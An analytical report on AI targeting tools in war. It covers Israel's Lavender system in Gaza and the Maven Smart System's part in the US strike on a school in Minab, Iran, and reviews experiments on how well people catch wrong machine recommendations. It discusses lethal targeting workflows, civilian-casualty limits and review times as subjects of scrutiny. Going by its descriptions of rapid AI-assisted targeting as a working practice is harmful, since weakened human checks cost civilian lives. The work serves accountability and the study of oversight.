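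The IDF also argues that the tools protect civilians. In a statement to the Washington Post, reprinted by NZ Herald, it said they had "minimised collateral damage" and made its staff's work more accurate. This is possible in principle, since a program that combines phone records, imagery and informants' reports could show an analyst that a suspect left Hamas years ago. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason for a process that includes AI to make more false identifications than a purely human one.

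A thorough check could have greatly reduced the errors. If analysts had caught 80 per cent of 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants, without rejecting any real militants, 740 errors would have remained among 34,040 people, or about 2 per cent. The officers described a much weaker check. They said they only made sure the person was male, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his brother.

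B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. Sixty checks would take 20 minutes, a small part of his day, although he presumably had other work. At half an hour per person, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 23 days. Another officer defended the short check, saying a junior militant was not worth the time. This suggests the army could have checked more carefully and chose not to, which weakens any claim that longer checks were not feasible.

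Both accounts may be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes what its regulations require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A unit can ignore a sound procedure, or a superior can temporarily relax it. B., one of the officers, said that permission to bomb also depended on an examination of the likely civilian harm.

Lawyers seem to have been involved too. An officer identified as A. said the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for an unusually high limit on civilian deaths. If so, the department judged a whole category of attacks at once, which the IDF says its procedures do not permit. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would resolve much of this disagreement, but the IDF does not appear to have published any.

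### Permissive rules on civilian deaths

The officers' evidence also supports the explanation that civilians died because the army permitted high civilian casualties, which has little to do with software errors. They said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For senior commanders it sometimes allowed more than 100, and one officer said it allowed about 300 in an attack on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. General Peter Gersten said that in the US campaign against Islamic State, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission, and the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

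In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes on homes, each home contains one man marked by Lavender and ten civilians. If Lavender is right about 90 of the men and everyone dies, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten men it wrongly marked. Perfect classification would spare the 110 civilians in those ten men's homes, but the other 900 would still die. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 attacks if planners correctly counted the people in each home.

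B. similarly said that after the first week the army lowered the limit from 15 to five, which made attacks very difficult because families were at home, and then raised it again. The expected death tolls in attacks on senior commanders also suggest that the rules mattered more than Lavender's mistakes, since Israeli intelligence already knew who those commanders were. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 investigation, told Democracy Now! that the systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, wiped out families.

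The IDF largely blames Hamas for the danger to civilians, saying the group places fighters and military equipment among them. The six officers partly agreed, and mentioned tunnels beneath hospitals and schools. But they said the army also routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

The rules largely explain why each strike killed so many civilians, but they do not alone explain why there were so many strikes. An army can make little use of permission to bomb junior militants at home unless it knows who they are and when they are there. When staff investigated each person by hand, the list contained a few dozen names. Lavender produced tens of thousands, and "Where's Daddy?" could track thousands of people at once. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks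 had fallen.

The tracking system also affected how many people died in each strike. It alerted officers when a man had joined his family, so even an accurate alert could lead to the deaths of his wife and children. Wolf observes that attacking people at home appears to maximise harm to civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

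It is unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer said it took place only in the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. Another officer said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Unless some of these dates are wrong, the army may have bombed many junior militants before that approval, and the software may have played a smaller part in those early deaths than the headline figures imply.

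The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped marking large numbers of junior militants for attacks on their homes. They attributed this partly to American pressure and partly to a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. It had also become harder to link people to houses, because most homes were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled.

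## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Israeli officers had used Lavender to look for people they had not yet identified, but this building had been in US military records for years, wrongly listed as a naval facility.

The strike came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when US forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan attacks. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times.

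### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs on one screen, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. Palantir built the system on Gotham, a product that police forces and companies also use. Air Force Times puts the value of the Pentagon's contract at $1.3 billion.

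The Maven Smart System also makes recommendations. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Users plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and the program helps them compare ways of hitting the target, including the fuel and munitions required. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

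Planners used to spend some of that time asking other people. A planner who wanted a site's history, a recent image and a list of available aircraft might have contacted three offices, and somebody in one of them might have known the site had changed. A single screen is much faster but removes those conversations.

Accounts differ on what Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, contributed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and writes that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the targets.

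These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If Claude summarised the files on 1,000 candidates, it contributed to 1,000 recommendations without necessarily choosing any of them. An accurate summary can also repeat an error. If a file wrongly describes a site as a naval base, the summary will too. No published account describes what Claude produced about Minab, if it produced anything.

The platform is a decision-support system because people formally approve the targets. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process. In October 2026, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what CNN's sources said about senior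 commanders approving the strikes.

### From naval base to school

The compound once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, so its military classification was presumably correct at first. The New York Times, as quoted by FlowingData, describes the school building as a former part of the base, but NDTV says the school was built almost a decade ago on land the unit had previously occupied. If the Times is right, the building may have looked much the same from above after it became a school, and most of the visible change was in the yard around it.

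Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly areas and play markings on the ground.

Some American analysts noticed the modifications and logged them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the military's main intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, the two central failures investigators found were a missed note from one analyst and systems that did not exchange data.

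The main database therefore still listed an IRGC facility as war approached. According to The Jerusalem Post, which cites the New York Times, data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

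According to NDTV, The New York Times also reported in June that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show that the walls and the football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The reported age may be approximate. Or officials may have had a picture of the school and not recognised it, which would fit Albergotti's statement that they missed "subtle changes" in the imagery. In that case, a newer picture might not have helped.

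Anyone who looked the place up by name had a good chance of learning that it was a school. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school had a website and was active on social media. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

### The warnings, the target list and the strike

The United States normally prepares attacks on fixed sites long in advance. Albergotti's sources said the compound would probably have been on a target list, compiled over decades, that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for the Minab compound.

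In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, and its urgency left less time to finalise targets. Senior commanders had warnings that some of their intelligence was severely out of date. Three sources told CNN that the commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the warnings were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

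Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Sites of the IRGC's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, were high on their list. The recommendation made sense given the record, because a real IRGC naval base near the strait would have been an obvious choice.

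Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound on 28 February, according to NDTV. AP (2026) reports that at least one US missile hit it. Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News, who helped to collect witness accounts, told NPR that one explosion shattered the preschool's windows and another strike quickly followed (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

President Trump at first blamed Iran, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out within two weeks of the strike that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. By then a US official and another person briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry had told reporters that outdated intelligence had probably led to an American strike, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

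### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count and a slightly higher one by independent investigators. EconoTimes attributes the higher count to a United Nations mission. Bloomberg's figures appear in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

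| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 | WBOI |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev, EconoTimes |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | The Straits Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

Other outlets reported totals of more than 160, 165, 170 or 175, mostly in the first weeks. The state media figure for children alone is higher than the total in any of the later detailed counts. Those counts are probably more reliable because they nearly agree and specify who the victims were. But they may not be fully independent, since investigators could have used some of the same local records.

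The prosecutor listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. His list accounts for 155 of the 156 deaths.

### The check that nobody performed

Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

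Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they said that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

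All of these statements can be true together. Nobody has published the specifications, so the following table is a reconstruction from press accounts of what each part of the process was for:

| Part of the process | Its apparent job | What it could do correctly in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Main intelligence database | Supply the stored classification of a site | Supply "IRGC facility" |
| Analysts' separate system | Keep analysts' remarks | Keep the remarks of 2019 |
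| Maven Smart System | Combine its inputs and recommend targets | Recommend a site that its inputs listed as an IRGC facility |
| Military lawyers | Judge whether the target, as described, is a military objective | Accept a naval facility as a military objective |
| Missile crew | Hit the coordinates | Hit the coordinates |

Everyone could do the job listed in the second column of this table, and a school full of children could still be approved as a target. Someone also had to check whether the record still matched the building. Staff who thought the software was checking this had less reason to check it themselves, and Palantir did not consider it the software's job.

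This kind of false belief changes how people interpret the absence of a warning. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 civilian sites with out-of-date records. If software checks the records and flags 18 of the 20, two civilian sites remain among the 982 targets without a warning, so the risk for each is about 0.2 per cent. If the software does not check the records, no target has a warning and the risk is 2 per cent. An officer who wrongly believes that the software checks them therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, even though the software has not malfunctioned.

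Ordinary tests of Maven's components would not show whether people would catch an outdated record. Engineers could use correct records to confirm that Maven displays each one correctly and ranks targets sensibly. To find the problem, testers would have had to plant outdated records in a realistic exercise and watch whether anyone caught them. The low scores of Maven's image recognition on tanks in snow are not relevant here, because nobody has reported that the image recognition picked out the school.

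The law requires planners to verify targets, and they cannot transfer that duty to a supplier by misunderstanding a contract. In practice, though, each group could believe that another had already verified the targets.

CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. If the databases contained warnings about old intelligence and senior commanders chose to bypass them, the Minab strike would have been less a failure of integration than a deliberate decision to accept a known risk.

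The reports may describe different people and different screens. A database can easily warn that nobody has reviewed a record for years, because it only has to compare dates, but noticing that a naval base now has a football pitch requires comparing the record with other evidence. Perhaps commanders saw a general warning about old records and approved the whole list anyway, while staff later in the process used Maven, saw no warning there, and assumed the content was sound. This would fit both reports, but no public evidence shows whether the database warnings were visible in Maven. If they were, the people who used Maven are much harder to excuse.

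Palantir has reportedly changed its software since the strike so that it can "re-review underlying intelligence", look for factors that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This is close to what the staff had expected in February. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not prove that Palantir was at fault, since a supplier may add a function because a customer now wants it.

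How much the new function would have helped in Minab depends on the data available to it. It could not have found the analysts' remarks from 2019 if their system was still unconnected. It would then have needed a recent satellite image or the school's website, and some way to match either one to the coordinates. Palantir does not appear to have published figures on how many bad records the function catches. Staff now have good reason to expect warnings and may check records even less themselves, which is a risk if the function misses many bad ones.

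### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By 11 March the total was 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day. The newspaper also reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven.

The number of strikes in a day does not directly measure how carefully anyone checked the targets, because staff could have spent years checking a list and then attacked everything on it in an hour. The short time for finalising the list was what mattered in Minab, and Washington largely controlled that because it chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack when there is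 no time to plan.

A basic check would not have taken long. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a current satellite image with the record and search for the site by name, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 25 analysts. Some sites would need far more time, but staff could identify those with a quick look. This estimate does not cover the other questions that real vetting would include.

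Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian-harm mitigation units by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If each target took 15 minutes, ten people could have looked at 1,000 targets in about three working days, while one person would need more than six weeks.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials thought a review could have reduced the risk, and specialists might at least have looked for the school instead of checking the naval base. However, such a review was not mandatory, so even a team of ten might not have examined the site. The staff cuts were a policy decision unrelated to how Maven works, but they made the other failures more dangerous by removing people who might have caught them.

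### People, data or software

In March, former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame. Thousands of analysts build the target lists, and they had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people. An internet search or a closer look at the satellite images might have prevented the strike.

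They are right that the error began before anyone used Maven. The wrong classification was years old, and staff with paper maps could have attacked the same building. Albergotti also points out that the military's AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, not to select fixed sites already on a list.

Albergotti's argument about what AI could have done is weaker. A capable program would have found the school only if someone had connected it to the right sources and told it to look. The Maven Smart System already had more than 150 inputs, and it still recommended the site. Albergotti wrote six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had expected the platform to flag stale data. Given that report, the blame can't be cleanly assigned to "humans, not AI", because one of the human mistakes was a false belief about the software.

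Critics see the platform as a larger factor. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on artificial intelligence as contributing factors. Officials also said Maven now dominates the process from the first intelligence inputs to the later stages of review. NDTV went further than these findings in its headline, which attributed the strikes to an AI "kill chain".

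Over-reliance on Maven is plausible, but its effect is hard to measure. Nobody has shown that the staff who expected warnings from Maven would otherwise have checked the site themselves, and they might have trusted the database instead. Maven may have contributed more by speeding up targeting, since a slower process could have put fewer sites on the first day's list. But an IRGC naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would probably have been on a shorter list too.

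Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that people risked relying too heavily on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review", but he did not say that this had happened in Minab.

Of the suspected causes, the outdated classification has the best support, because officials described it to several news organisations and commercial images confirm that the site had changed. The accounts of bypassed warnings and of a misplaced expectation about Maven each rely mainly on anonymous officials and one outlet's reporting. If those officials are right, the school could have been saved by someone copying the 2019 remarks into the main database, a commander heeding the warnings, or a reviewer looking at a recent image.

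### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council created a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate human rights abuses there. On 17 September 2026, the mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects in Minab. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war news site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's findings at length.

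The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It found that US forces had meant to hit the building, but it did not find that they knew it was a school. Readers could therefore easily misunderstand Anzalone's summary that the US "intentionally targeted a school building".

The UN mission's case depends on recklessness. According to *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. The United States had not updated its databases or confirmed that the building was a military objective. The mission concluded that US forces directed the strikes at the building while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object, and that this was worse than negligence.

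Awareness is the hardest part to establish from outside. An outdated record shows that someone was careless, but not that anyone knew of the danger. CNN's report about bypassed warnings would help establish awareness, because a commander who reads that the intelligence is severely out of date and proceeds anyway has accepted a risk. An officer who saw only Maven's screen and honestly believed the software had checked the data may have been careless without being reckless, particularly if a superior had told him that Maven performed such checks.

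The mission made its finding about the United States, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person knew of the risk. That could be difficult because different people may have seen the analysts' remarks, the warnings, the recommendation and the approval. A fact-finding mission also uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal court and cannot bring a case, but national courts or the International Criminal Court could use its evidence.

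The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports hall in the city of Lamerd. The US denies carrying out that attack, and no report connects it with Maven.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". Shalev said the investigators had written to Washington three times without a reply.

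### The unpublished inquiry

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Staff completed both within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

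A US official gave CNN a different explanation. He said the Pentagon had opened an independent inquiry in place of the third stage, because the case clearly needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted his findings in April. Central Command then held on to them, and the official said the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years. One of CNN's other sources said the military could have done both reviews at once.

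Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but doubted that anyone could write a conclusive report.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon personnel they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times, which carried the article, also describes proposals in Congress to force the report's release. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, although officials familiar with it had described it as nearly complete for several months. On 23 October, EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished, and there appears to be no later public report of its release.

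The inquiry could answer questions that anonymous officials have left open. Maven Smart System records might show when staff entered the Minab site into the system, whether the screen displayed the age of the intelligence, and how long anyone looked at the entry before approving the strike. Interviews could reveal why staff expected the software to flag stale data. If an instructor or a Palantir employee had told them it would, the fault would lie partly in training or in how the company dealt with its customer. If they had assumed it, better training might have corrected the assumption.

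It is also unclear which lawyers saw the target, what they knew about its age, and whether any legal review of the platform had covered this use. House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation.

Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to CNN's sources. The sources said the information could have helped commanders still attacking targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes. Other incidents with civilian casualties followed over the next months, but without the records, nobody outside the military can tell whether outdated files contributed to those too.

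## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Operational tests and legal reviews both rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Pentagon testers must assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour, and a lawyer may approve a target-recommendation program because an officer will examine each recommendation. Researchers have measured how well people catch such mistakes, though mostly with volunteers and invented targets.

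To catch a wrong recommendation, an officer needs evidence against it, time to examine that evidence, the skill to understand it and the authority to say no. The number of rejections alone is a poor measure of how well the officer checks, because the officer must also reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 people as targets, of whom 100 are civilians. An officer who rejects 200 names at random would, on average, leave 720 fighters and 80 civilians, so 10 per cent of the list is still wrong. A second officer rejects only 125 names, but 80 of them are civilians. This leaves 855 fighters and 20 civilians, so about 2 per cent of the list is wrong.

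Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes in 1988. Its Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

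### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round. In most rounds, they answered, received a recommendation from a "team member" described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

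Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a modest background, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

These figures measure how often people changed their minds, and a change could correct a mistake as well as cause one. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser.

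The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. In some rounds they told participants that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that it was still being tested. People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer after the first description, although the advice was no better. The average effect was under two percentage points, but it was larger among people who already trusted AI. People also deferred to humans, and were most likely to switch when the adviser was a human analyst described as well tested. If officers react the same way, a successful test could make them check the tool's output slightly less.

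### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures include rounds with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

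The researchers think military education and training with AI explain much of the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill at this task probably does not fully explain it.

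The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably misleading. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who had the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected the advice.

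If so, the 8.3 per cent understates how often cadets gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it, because some cadets started with a wrong answer and had no right one to give up. If the practice scores are a rough guide to first answers, the rate would be about 11 per cent for cadets and 35 per cent for the public, so the cadets would still look much better.

### Simulated decisions to kill

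*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people deferred far more often. It tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Each participant flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians.

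After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random and contradicted the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

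| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were less accurate than coin tosses would have been. Their first answers were right about two times in three, so most of the robot's random objections were to right answers. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a scale of 100, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box had nearly as much influence as a talking humanoid, with 65 per cent of answers changed.

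Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people may resist a mistaken recommendation to attack more than a mistaken one to hold fire.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst can usually look at an image again. The experiment is closer to the situation of an officer who sees only a name and a score, because that officer also has no evidence to look back at.

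Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer who receives a list of nominations sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. This could make automation bias worse in practice than in these experiments, but neither experiment tested this.

### Evidence that people distrust machines

Other researchers have found that people are reluctant to rely on AI for decisions about killing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but caution that this was a single study with clear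 limitations. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes an abstract reporting that trust in military AI varies with a person's predispositions, the stakes and the information on the screen.

These results show how willing people are to approve a strike, but a reluctant person can still be bad at spotting errors. More detail may help officers tell a depot from a home, which would give them reason to trust the system more. But if it only makes every recommendation look better supported, they will also approve more of the wrong ones.

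In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with a robot or human adviser, no participant in the robot group mentioned following the robot's advice blindly, and several questioned whether a computer could understand morality at all. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of errors, because people who defer to a machine may not notice it or may not want to admit it. The cadets' doubts were also about moral advice, and someone who would never ask a computer whether killing is justified might still trust one to identify what is in a building.

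### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which compared military staff with software from several companies. The software did very well.

In the second experiment, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was "on par" with them in accuracy. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the software's plans would work.

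The third experiment covered whole courses of action, such as which route a bomber should take and which other aircraft should support it. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

The human participants were at a disadvantage that these numbers don't reflect. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, on its limits. The Air Force deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, and some of the participants were quite junior. They used unclassified stand-ins for their normal data and had to absorb about 20 pages beforehand. The company behind the best tool had carefully converted all of this material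 into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

Even with these caveats, the results are good evidence that software can help with planning. People forget details under pressure, and a plan that overlooks an aircraft's fuel can get the crew killed. A planner who gets a decent draft in a minute could spend the other 18 minutes checking it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point, so she was clearly not accepting everything.

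But the weapon-matching task began with a target already identified. Software could solve every such problem correctly and still recommend a missile for a school that a database wrongly lists as a naval base. The published scores also measure only the quality of the plans, and the Air Force does not appear to have published how often operators caught a bad one.

The ability to recognise bad recommendations is important because the tools produce so many options. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. For one tool, 70 per cent of solutions were valid, and its developers could have raised that above 90 per cent with a single adjustment. At 70 per cent, somebody would have to recognise the 90 bad options in every 300.

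A better tool would produce fewer bad options, but people might miss a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 97 per cent of a tool's plans were good, an operator would see a bad one about once in every 33 plans and could easily get out of the habit of looking for it.

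The Air Force has continued this work in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions in a follow-on experiment. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week event at which researchers collected data on operators' workload.

### Minutes per target

The time available for each check depends on three numbers:

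minutes per nomination = reviewers × hours worked × 60 / nominations

Ten reviewers working for 24 hours have 14,400 minutes between them. That is 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations and under three minutes for each of 5,000. In practice this means ten desks that are staffed day and night, which takes 20 or 30 people. If the office has only ten people in total, the time is much shorter:

| Hours worked by each of ten reviewers | Time each for 1,000 nominations | Time each for 5,000 nominations |
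|---|---|---|
| 24 (relief staff take over the desks) | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 12 | 7.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 8 | 4.8 minutes | 58 seconds |

In fourteen minutes, an analyst has roughly enough time for the image comparison and name search that might have revealed the school in Minab. In three minutes, an analyst can perhaps do one of these, with no time left to look for civilians nearby. If two people must approve each target independently, every figure in the table halves. An Israeli officer described 20-second approvals, which would let ten desks process 43,200 nominations a day, but Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong.

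Staff have more time for each new target if they investigated most of the others in advance. Suppose they have already investigated 900 of the 1,000 targets and need only five minutes each to confirm that nothing has changed. This takes 4,500 minutes and leaves 99 minutes for each of the 100 new targets. But staff must spend the five minutes looking for changes at the site, not confirming that an old file is complete. An army also cannot investigate most moving targets in advance.

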